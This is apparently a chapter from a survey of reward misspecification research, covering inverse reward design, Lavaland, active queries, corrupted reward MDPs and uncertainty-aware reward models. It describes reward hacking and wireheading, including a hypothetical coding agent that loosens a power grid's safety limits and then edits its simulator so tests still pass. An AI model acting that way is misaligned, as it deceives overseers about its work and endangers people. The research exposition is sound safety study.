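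### Two approximations

The first approximation replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies $w_0, \dots, w_{N-1}$. The robot plans with each of them in the training environment and records the resulting feature counts $\phi_i$. It then computes

$$\hat Z(w) = e^{\beta\, w \cdot \phi_w} + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} e^{\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i}$$

where $\phi_w$ is the behaviour the robot would produce if the designer had written the candidate true reward itself. The planning for the sampled proxies only has to happen once, because their feature counts are the same whichever candidate the robot is considering.

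The first term of this formula differs between versions of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper. The conference proceedings have $e^{w \cdot \phi_w}$, without β. One copy of the preprint has only $w \cdot \phi_w$, without the exponential, and another has the form shown above. Only the form above treats the candidate like every other proxy, as the exact formula does. The proceedings version agrees with it when β is 1. The version without an exponential must be a misprint, since the term would be negative whenever every route has a cost.

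Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included the candidate in the sum because they found that it helped. A plausible reason is that if none of the sampled proxies leads to good behaviour under a candidate, the sum is too small and that candidate looks too likely. Including the candidate prevents this by adding the best behaviour under it to the sum.

The second approximation compares the robot's behaviour with all possible routes instead of with the behaviour that other proxies would produce:

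$$Z(w) = \left(\int e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi)}\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\xi$ runs over routes. With this constant, the posterior is the same as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning after β demonstrations. In practice, the robot works out what it would do in the training environment with the proxy. It then pretends that it has watched a person do this β times and infers her reward from these imaginary demonstrations. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it imagines.

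In the yard example, which has two proxies and two routes, the approximation is exact when β is 1. When β is 3, it makes the robot 87 percent sure that the owner likes the dirt path, while the exact answer is 81 percent. The answers differ because three noisy demonstrations are not quite the same evidence as one proxy from a more careful designer.

### Why uncertainty alone doesn't avoid the lava

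Suppose each step on dirt earns a reward of −1, and lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 per cell with equal probability. A robot that has never encountered lava has no reason to rule out +10. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that for all the robot knows, the new terrain could be a magic carpet that takes it straight to the gold.

There was no lava in training, so lava's value did not affect how well any proxy worked there. The likelihood is therefore the same for all three values, and the posterior for lava equals the prior.

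The robot now has to choose between a shortcut with two cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour with six cells of dirt.

| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| If lava is worth −10 | −12 | −6 |
| If lava is worth 0 | −2 | −6 |
| If lava is worth +10 | +8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

A robot that follows the proxy literally takes the shortcut, because Alice left lava out of the proxy and so gave it a value of 0. A robot that has the full posterior but maximises average reward also takes the shortcut, because the average value of lava is 0 too. Uncertainty about lava makes the robot take the detour only if it also plans for the worst case.

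Under this prior, the detour is on average 4 points worse than the shortcut, so worst-case planning needs a justification. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell defended it as a rough way to account for the fact that surprises can be catastrophic, without specifying exactly how likely each catastrophe is. He said the paper used a Gaussian prior out of laziness and that the prior should give more weight to disastrous failures. Filan pointed out that heavier tails would not help if they were symmetric, because extreme gains would balance extreme losses. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the bad tail should be heavy.

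An average-reward planner with such a prior can be careful too. If the robot gives lava a 5 percent chance of being worth −100 and a 95 percent chance of being worth 0, the shortcut is worth −7 on average, so the robot takes the detour. But somebody has to put that 5 percent into the prior, since a proxy tested without lava provides no evidence for it.

A less extreme rule combines the average with the worst outcomes. Brown, Niekum and Petrik, in *Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximise a weighted sum of the average reward and the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. When that share is a third, the robot in the example takes the detour if the average reward has a weight below 0.6.

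### What the designer wrote but never tested

Suppose Alice did think of lava and wrote −10 for it, but tested the robot only on maps without any. The robot learns nothing from her −10, because the three possible values produce the same behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this surprising consequence of the core assumption, since they hold that rewards leading to similar training behaviour are equally likely whichever one the designer wrote.

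Ignoring the untested weight on lava does no harm with a worst-case planner, which avoids lava anyway. But if the designer had written +10 for a new kind of gold and never tested it, the robot would ignore that weight and avoid the gold. This makes sense if untested weights are mostly accidents, but it throws away useful information when a designer sets a weight deliberately.

One relevant test would fix the problem. Suppose Alice tests the robot on the map with the shortcut and the detour, and her proxy sends it on the detour. If β is 1 and the only other proxy would have sent it over the lava, the probability that lava is worth −10 rises from 33 to 98 percent. Even an average-reward planner now takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a designer who notices that the development environment lacks some terrain should add it. He also said that designers choose their tests partly to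 communicate what they consider important, a motive the model leaves out.

### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case planner works with a finite sample of candidate rewards from the posterior. In their appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare two versions. The first looks for the route whose total reward is highest under the least favourable candidate:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

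The second takes the least favourable candidate separately at every step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w \cdot \phi(s_t)$$

The per-step version is more cautious because different steps can have different worst cases. Suppose the sample contains two candidates, one in which lava is worth −10 and ice +10, and another in which the values are reversed. A route that crosses one cell of each is worth 0 under both candidates, so the first version doesn't penalize it. The per-step version counts each cell as −10, for a total of −20.

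The per-step version is also easier to compute. Each state has a single worst value, so the robot can plan as in an ordinary MDP. In the whole-route version, the reward doesn't split into separate rewards for each state, so the robot needs a different method, such as linear programming.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both versions before their main experiment and found the per-step one substantially more robust. They suspected the sampling was the reason. The per-step version only requires each kind of terrain to look bad in at least one sampled reward, while the whole-route version requires a single sampled reward in which every kind of terrain looks bad.

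For example, suppose three new kinds of terrain each have a one-in-three chance of being worth −10, and the robot draws ten reward functions. There is about a 95 percent chance that every terrain is worth −10 in at least one of the ten, but only a 31 percent chance that all three are worth −10 in the same one. So the per-step version may do better partly because its extra caution makes up for a small sample.

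### The reference point

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why. Inference determines how much better one option is than another, but leaves the overall level of the rewards open. If a candidate reward function gives every option 50 points less, the designer's behaviour is just as likely, so the evidence can't rule that candidate out. When the planner looks for the least favourable candidate, it may pick one because its overall level is low, even if the route scores well against the alternatives under that candidate.

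The constants don't change which option an average-reward planner chooses, because they raise or lower every option's average by the same amount. They can reverse a worst-case planner's decision, as in the lava example when the robot measures the value of each route relative to the other.

| Value of lava | Shortcut relative to detour | Detour relative to shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | +6 |
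| 0 | +4 | −4 |
| +10 | +14 | −14 |
| Worst case | −6 | −14 |

The option used as the reference point always has a value of 0. If that is the detour, the worst case for the shortcut is −6, so the robot takes the detour. If it is the shortcut, the worst case for the detour is −14, because the robot might miss out on valuable lava, so it takes the shortcut. In general, a worst-case planner sticks with the reference option unless another option is better under every candidate.

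So someone has to choose a point on which all the candidates agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered three:

- **The initial state.** Every candidate gives the starting position a value of 0. If the robot is very uncertain, it tries to stay where it is.
- **The training feature counts.** Every candidate gives a value of 0 to the average features the robot would have met in training. If it is uncertain, it tries to reproduce what it did there.
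- **All the other routes.** The planner subtracts the logarithm of the maximum entropy normalising constant, so the score of a route is the logarithm of its probability under that candidate. The robot then prefers routes that compare reasonably well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a route like those it had taken in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Staying put is probably sensible for a robot in a yard, but a car on a motorway needs a different fallback.

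Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan that a robot can't work out what to do when it doesn't know what to do, so a person has to decide that in advance. He considered this one of the project's more interesting lessons. Inverse reward design therefore still needs the designer to specify something correctly, though a fallback may be easier to get right than a penalty for every hazard.

### The Lavaland experiments

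Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a gridworld with dirt, grass, targets and lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They generated the maps at random, with neighbouring cells likely to have the same terrain.

In the first two of the four conditions, the robot received simple indicators of the terrain. In the other two, it received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and nobody had built an indicator for lava.

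| Condition | The proxy | What goes wrong on the test maps |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Random weights on terrain indicators | Training gave no information about the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Random weights on the indicators of two sensors | Lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | A linear function of the 50 numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets | The function gives lava an arbitrary value |
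| Classifier features | +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, as labelled by a classifier | The classifier has to call lava one of the three |

The raw-observation proxy used the same three values as targets for the fit.

The side-effects condition works like the lava example above. In the reward-hacking condition, the two sensors always agreed in training, so the reward could rely on either. Suppose a target is worth +1 and grass −0.2. A reward based on the sensor that mistakes lava for a target gives the lava +1, while a reward based on the other sensor gives it −0.2. Both give a real target +1. If the proxy relies on the mistaken sensor, a robot that takes the proxy literally will go to the lava when it is closer than the real target. A worst-case planner that considers both rewards prefers the real target. This resembles the corrupted reward signals that Everitt and colleagues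 studied, except that here the robot has a second sensor that doesn't make the same mistake.

The raw-observation condition is more impressive because the robot has no concept of lava. It can still detect unfamiliar terrain because the training data do not determine all 50 weights. The three kinds of terrain in training have only three average observations, so the weights can change in at least 47 independent ways without changing the average reward of any of the three. Some of these changes give lava a very low reward, and the posterior includes them because they would have made little difference in training.

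The outcome measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. Robots that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning touched it less often than robots that followed the proxy literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the results only as bar charts, without percentages, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear. They describe the results for raw observations as essentially the same as those for the first two conditions. With classifier features, every method did much worse.

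"Inverse Reward Design" gives a separate reason for each kind of robot. The literal robot relies on a classifier that labels each cell separately, so a map with several lava cells gives the classifier several chances to mistake lava for a target. If the chance were 10 percent per cell, for example, a map with ten lava cells would have a 65 percent chance of containing at least one false target, and one is enough to mislead the robot.

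Inference is the difficult part for the robot that uses inverse reward design. It looks for rewards that are linear in the 50 numbers, but its training behaviour comes from a proxy defined on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. It therefore has to find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is. With raw observations, the proxy is already linear, so finding such a reward is much easier.

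### Limits of the experiments

Whether a robot touches lava is a narrow measure of success, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. It also doesn't show how often the cautious robots reached the target or how much longer their routes were. The new terrain was always bad, so avoiding anything unfamiliar was always right. The same behaviour would have looked like a failure if the test maps had contained a new kind of treasure, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the posterior better, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea.

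The choice of planner may have made the results look somewhat better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose per-step minimisation and the training reference point after comparing the alternatives on the side-effects and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland, which were also two of the four conditions in the main experiment. The other two conditions, with raw observations and classifier features, are a fairer test because they played no part in that choice, but they also used small maps with a single new hazard.

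It is also unclear whether the method would work in more complicated settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on the conference, calls the results encouraging but points out that the robot avoids reward hacking by noticing that two sensors disagree. Such disagreements might be much harder to detect in a complex environment. The robot also has to solve a planning problem many times during inference, which takes little computation on a small grid but much more for a robot with a complicated body or a long task.

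### When the true reward is not among the candidates

The method can only recover a reward that is among the possibilities it is given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose sensors record each terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. They say a reward that is a linear function of those amounts is unlikely to represent what the designer wants.

This could go badly wrong with the paper's own colour scheme for the maps, in which targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, pure yellow is the sum of pure red and pure green. Any linear reward that fits the training values of +1 for targets and −0.2 for grass must therefore give lava +1.2, more than the target. Worst-case planning would not help, because every candidate that fits would give lava this same value.

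The same kind of failure occurs in Milli and colleagues' obedience model, where a robot without a feature for flowers concluded that the owner liked grass. Inverse reward design protects the robot from hazards it is still uncertain about after training, but not from hazards its features make it confident about.

The model leaves out systematic bias, so under the model a designer is equally likely to make any two errors that do equal harm. Real designers may have habits, such as rewarding whatever is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test the model on people, because a program generated all the proxies in Lavaland. They planned to study systematic errors and human designers in later work.

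## Using reward uncertainty: queries, several proxies and caution

A robot that could ask its designer about unfamiliar terrain would not have to choose between being reckless and being too cautious. Some of the researchers behind inverse reward design soon worked on what such a robot should ask and how to make reward functions easier for people to write.

### Asking the designer

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the designer choose repeatedly between reward functions instead of writing a single one. In their example, Alice is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function penalises only price, so the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job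 done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheap.

Inverse reward design alone can't prevent this mistake. Alice's reward function shows that the $7 flight is the best on the training list, but that flight would be the best whether or not she minded flying overnight. The assistant needs to know how she ranks the flights she doesn't want, so it asks her to choose between two reward functions that ignore stops. With the first, it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the second, an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so if the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding the overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her.

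Questions like this can reveal much more than the designer's favourite proxy. With five proxies, knowing a perfectly rational designer's favourite distinguishes at most five cases. Comparing the proxies in pairs can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings is hers.

The assistant picks the question with the highest expected information gain about the true reward:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r^*)\big]$$

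$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose the assistant has two equally likely candidates for the true reward and a question with two possible answers. If Alice would give each answer 50 percent of the time under both rewards, her answer is uncertain but reveals nothing about the true reward, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If she would give one answer 90 percent of the time under the first reward and the other answer 90 percent of the time under the second, the gain is 1 − 0.47, or about half a bit. The second term therefore makes the assistant less likely to ask questions that Alice herself would find hard to answer.

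Searching all possible questions would take too long, because a pool of 100 proxies contains about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues instead build each set one proxy at a time, adding the one that raises the expected gain most, which takes roughly 500 evaluations. They also do all the planning in advance so the designer doesn't have to wait.

A designer may find it hard to compare reward functions that differ in many ways, so the researchers also tried "feature queries". The designer sets the weights of one to three features, for example with sliders, and the program chooses the other weights to make her answer as informative as possible.

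They tested both kinds of question on a choice between 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10 by 10 gridworld with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. After each of 20 questions, they measured how much true reward the robot lost in 100 new environments by not knowing the true reward. The robot learned more from large questions at first, but after as few as five questions, small ones did better than ordinary inverse reward design. Actively chosen questions did better than random ones, and building them one proxy at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random candidates.

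The experiments also included a nonlinear true reward, which depended on hundreds of interactions between features. The robot could still learn it well from questions about simple linear proxies, because it learns from the behaviour a proxy produces and not from the proxy's form. But when the robot ignored interactions and wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident and still performed badly on the new environments.

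In these tests, a program played the designer, following the robot's model of her with exactly the amount of noise the robot assumed. Real designers would match the model less closely. The method also can't learn what gold is worth if there was none in training, just as the original method learned nothing about lava. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to address this by extending the method to design training environments as well as questions.

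The method also requires someone to know which features might matter. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) drops this requirement and uses human feedback to correct a reward function that may omit an important objective.

### One reward function per environment

A reward function has to balance everything that matters in every environment. A household robot, for example, should keep its distance from fragile objects and from people, especially their heads. If a designer adjusts the weights until the robot behaves well in one room, it may behave badly in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each room, and the robot then combines them.

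The robot treats each proxy as evidence about the same true reward. With proxies $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N$ written for environments $\tilde M_1, \dots, \tilde M_N$, the posterior is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the true reward, the proxy for one room does not depend on the proxies for the others. This assumption fails if the designer copies her weights from one room to the next. For example, if the proxies for two similar yards both favour the dirt path and are independent, the robot should be 78 percent sure that the owner likes the path, but if the second proxy was copied from the first, it should stay at 65 percent.

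This method is meant to make a good reward function easier to specify. It is not meant to make the robot cautious, because the robot plans for the average reward once it has the posterior.

### Tests with human designers

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people, which the inverse reward design paper had left for future work. Thirty people wrote rewards for five gridworlds, and 60 wrote them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants set the reward weights with sliders. Each participant wrote a separate reward for each of the five environments in one condition and a single reward for all of them in the other.

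On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time than writing a single one, and the resulting robot lost 69.8 percent less true reward in new environments. People also found it much easier. In the gridworld study, they rated ease of use at an average of 5.49 for separate rewards and 2.35 for a single one.

Another comparison tested the 2017 paper's method, inverse reward design, on the single reward each participant had written. In the gridworlds, this produced a lower loss than following the reward literally, so the method can help with rewards written by people as well as those generated by a program. The separate rewards still did significantly better.

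Further studies showed when dividing the work helps. With five kinds of terrain, it helped most when each map contained three or four. It made little difference when each map contained only two, because the trade-offs were already easy, or all five, because the designer had to consider every kind of terrain on every map. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. People took longer on maps where few reward functions produced the right route, but the robot learned more from those maps, because a reward that worked there was more likely to be close to the true one.

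Participants had an easier task than real designers do. The researchers showed them the route the robot should take and asked for weights that would produce it, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted or anticipate a hazard. The studies measured how well people tune weights, but didn't test whether they would overlook a hazard, as Alice did with lava.

Neither follow-up paper replaced the original model of designers' errors, which leaves out systematic bias. Booth, Knox and colleagues named two kinds of error, overfitting and invalid task specifications, in the title of their 2023 paper on trial-and-error reward design. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) checks the finished reward instead of modelling the errors. It measures how well the reward's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a person's, so the check is only as good as the person's stated preferences.

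### One formula for many kinds of feedback

If a written reward is just one more choice a person makes, the same model should work for other kinds of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe each kind by the set of options the person was choosing from and a "grounding function" $\psi$ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that she picks option $c$ is then

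$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[r(\psi(c))]}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[r(\psi(c'))]}}$$

The translation is necessary because a sentence or button press has no reward apart from that of the behaviour it leads to.

| Feedback | Options | Robot behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes shown | The routes themselves |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have taken | The routes themselves |
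| Off switch | Switch the robot off, or do nothing | The route so far followed by standing still, or the route it had planned |
| Instruction in words | Everything the person could have said | Any route that fits the instruction |
| Proxy reward | Every proxy the designer could have written | The routes the robot would take with that proxy |

In the lava example, the robot could learn nothing about lava from the proxy. Suppose the target is worth 5 and the robot sets off on the shortcut, which has two cells of dirt at −1 each and one cell of lava. The route is worth −7, 3 or 13, depending on whether lava is worth −10, 0 or +10. The owner immediately switches the robot off, an outcome worth 0. With a β of 1, she would almost certainly do this if lava were worth −10, but only about 5 percent of the time if it were worth 0 and almost never if it were worth +10. If the robot initially considered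 the three values equally likely, it should now be 95 percent sure that lava is worth −10, so it should avoid lava in future even when she isn't watching.

People also reveal preferences without meaning to. Jeon and colleagues point out that a neat row of shoes by the door is evidence that somebody cares about keeping them neat, since shoes don't end up that way on their own. Even a person's choice of feedback type can count as evidence under the same formula.

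But the robot rarely sees the full list of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing it wrongly can make the inference worse. Freedman and colleagues later measured this problem. The formula also treats every kind of feedback as noisily rational, so a robot using it would still mistake a smoker's habit for a preference.

### How much a safe reward function must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward function would have to contain before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. They start from the same problem as inverse reward design but don't build on or cite it, and their agent takes the proxy literally.

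The model has a true reward $r^*$ and a proxy $\hat r$. Both depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies somewhere between two baselines. The first, the contemporary value $V_0$, is the best expected result without any information about the world or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network would probably just fall over, so it would be useless but mostly harmless. The second, the primordial value $\bar V$, is the best expected result from maximising an uninformed reward function, which they expect to be close to zero and far below $V_0$. A superintelligent robot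 that maximised a random reward function would be competent enough to rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains software for a power grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so the code still passes. The designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but could not list every trick in advance.

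The main theorem gives a minimum for the information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent's expected result is to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the average chance that an agent trying to bring about outcome $o$ would succeed, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result of maximising the best uninformed reward. The last factor, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The first factor is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, she needs a list of roughly a million safe outcomes to be confident that the agent can reach one of them.

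The size of this minimum depends heavily on the values chosen. If the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, the last factor is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that a single outcome of the coding agent takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. But their derivation counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a billion were safe, picking one out would take about 30 bits, however long its description. Their figure therefore requires safe outcomes to be extraordinarily rare.

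They may be that rare if nearly every possible sequence of computer logs is gibberish. In that case, though, a short rule could exclude the gibberish, and the theorem doesn't allow for such rules. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one power cut is bad gives no information about whether another is bad. It also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve.

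A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, because outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable together or not at all. The argument is weaker when some outcomes in a group are attainable and others aren't. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable one time in 1,000, independently of the others. At least one is then attainable 63 percent of the time, so the first factor in the formula falls from 1,000 to 1.6.

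Within its assumptions, the theorem also applies to a robot that treats the proxy as evidence and maximises the average reward under its posterior. That average is a fixed reward function, and the proof begins with this case. A robot that does nothing when it is unsure may escape the theorem's conclusion, since useless behaviour counts as safe. A robot that keeps asking questions may also escape it, because the result covers only rewards fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn preferences as one remedy. They also prove that a proxy with very little information can still improve on $V_0$ if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained and some of the best uninformed policies are better than others.

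It is unclear how far the theorem applies to current AI systems. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model does not explicitly maximise an objective while people use it.

### Repairing proxies and measuring doubt

Work on uncertain rewards now often concerns language models, where a reward model trained on people's comparisons replaces a handwritten reward. Like the 2017 paper's method, the methods in the papers below are meant to avoid trusting a proxy everywhere. They resemble inverse reward design more than they extend it, because they do not model a designer who wrote a reward with particular environments in mind.

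The paper closest in aim, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty, 2025), still starts from a handwritten proxy. Its method adds a correction to the proxy, learned from people's preferences between examples of the agent's behaviour. A proxy that is wrong about lava may be right about everything else, so correcting a few steps can be enough, though Alice would still have to see an example with lava in it. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer preferences to produce good behaviour than learning a reward from scratch.

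Researchers working on language models often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists this method alongside lower confidence bounds, which replace an estimated reward with a value near the bottom of its plausible range. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each answer, from which the training program can calculate a single adjusted reward. One standard rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. If the multiple is 0.5, an answer with an average reward of 2 and a variance of 3 has an adjusted reward of 0.5. It ranks below a more predictable answer with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5, whose adjusted reward is 1.25.

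Other methods change how much the model learns from each answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens updates where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does something similar within GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO normally treats all reward estimates as equally reliable, so an answer whose reward is badly overestimated can have a large influence on training. The paper reports less reward hacking and better answers than standard GRPO on three datasets.

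Several reward models trained on similar data may share a mistake, so their scores can agree closely and still be wrong, much as every candidate reward in the coloured version of Lavaland overvalued lava. Lowering an answer's score for uncertainty also penalises unusual answers that are excellent.

There is no settled way to measure the uncertainty either. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model and found that the best one varied from case to case. It tested the reward models without using them to train a language model, so its rankings may not carry over to training.

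## Why a corrupted reward signal defeats learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may have no written reward function to interpret. It gets a number after each step, and if a bug or faulty sensor changes that number, the agent has only the altered value to learn from. Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent in this position can do reliably well without some assumption about the errors, and that an agent can still fail badly under assumptions that seem generous.

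### The corrupt reward MDP

The model is an ordinary MDP with a corruption function added. True rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a state $s$ has the true reward $\dot R(s)$, the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. In most states it leaves the number unchanged. But suppose a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. There, the corruption function turns every true reward into 1.

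The agent always knows which state it is in, but it never sees the true reward. The true rewards, the corruption function and the effects of the agent's actions stay the same over time. The agent doesn't know any of them at the start and knows only a class of possible worlds that includes the real one.

Reward corruption covers several kinds of failure. In the boat race, the designers rewarded the wrong thing, and in the shower, the sensor is broken. An agent might also take control of the channel that delivers its reward and give itself the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. The name recalls 1950s experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their brains through an electrode, and some kept pressing instead of eating. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds that a reward inferred from an imperfect person can be corrupt too. The smoker's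 apparent love of cigarettes would be an example.

This broad model treats failures alike even when they need different remedies. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later distinguished reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, from gaming a reward function that it leaves intact. Preventing an agent from rewriting its reward program would stop one kind of wireheading, but it would not have made the boat finish the race.

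### Corruption and noise

Most reinforcement learning methods can handle random errors in the reward. Suppose the kitchen's true reward is 0.6 and each reading is off by up to 0.3, with errors that average zero. After a thousand visits, the average reading will probably be within about 0.01 of the true reward. The shower's corrupted reading is 1 on every visit, so more visits only make the robot more certain of the wrong value.

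Everitt and colleagues rejected the simple assumption that the observed reward is never far from the true one, because all their examples violate it. Other theorists limit the total corruption over time, as in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022). That suits occasional faults, but a shower that adds the same error on every visit will exceed any fixed limit if the robot stays there long enough.

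### Every world has a mirror world

The paper measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world in the class. If the class includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, the no-free-lunch theorem applies, and every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

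Everitt and colleagues left the proof out of the conference version and gave it in a longer report. It takes five steps:

1. Take any world and build its mirror. Wherever the true reward is $R$, make it $1-R$. Then change the corruption function so that it first turns $1-R$ back into $R$ and then does what it did before. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds.
2. A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so any policy behaves the same way in both worlds.
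3. At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If a policy expects to collect $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it therefore expects $t-G$ in the mirror.
4. Let $M$ be the most that any policy could collect in the first world and $m$ the least. The policy's regret there is $M-G$. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror is $t-m$, so the regret there is $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$.
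5. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is half of that or more. But $M-m$ is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world. Choosing the world where this difference is largest proves the theorem.

Suppose the house robot can spend each step in the shower or the kitchen.

| | Shower | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0 |
| True reward if the sensor is right | 1 | 0 |
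| True reward in the mirror world | 0 | 1 |

If the robot spends 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 0 in one world and 100 in the other. If it spends 70 steps in the shower and 30 in the kitchen, its regret is 30 or 70. The lowest regret it can guarantee is 50, which it gets by dividing its time equally between the two. It could do that by tossing a coin at every step.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, contains a more natural version of the problem. An agent waters tomatoes and gets a reward for each one that looks watered. If it steps onto a certain square, a bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. A designer knows this is a malfunction, but the agent has no way to tell the bucket from a sprinkler that really waters all the plants.

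The proof resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about the tea drinker. In both cases, reversing two hidden things at once leaves the observations unchanged, so more observations of the same kind can't help.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but some guesses are still better than others. If nine out of ten such sensors work, a robot that stays in the shower for 100 steps has an expected regret of only 10. However, the robot can't learn that proportion from its rewards, so it needs another source of information.

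### One independent check

In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) turned the mirror worlds into a game for language models. One of two buttons earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. The reports are accurate for four rounds. If they then reverse, either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started lying, and the reports from then on would be the same in both cases. The models also received an independent record of the true result of one later round. Under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so this record shows which of the two happened.

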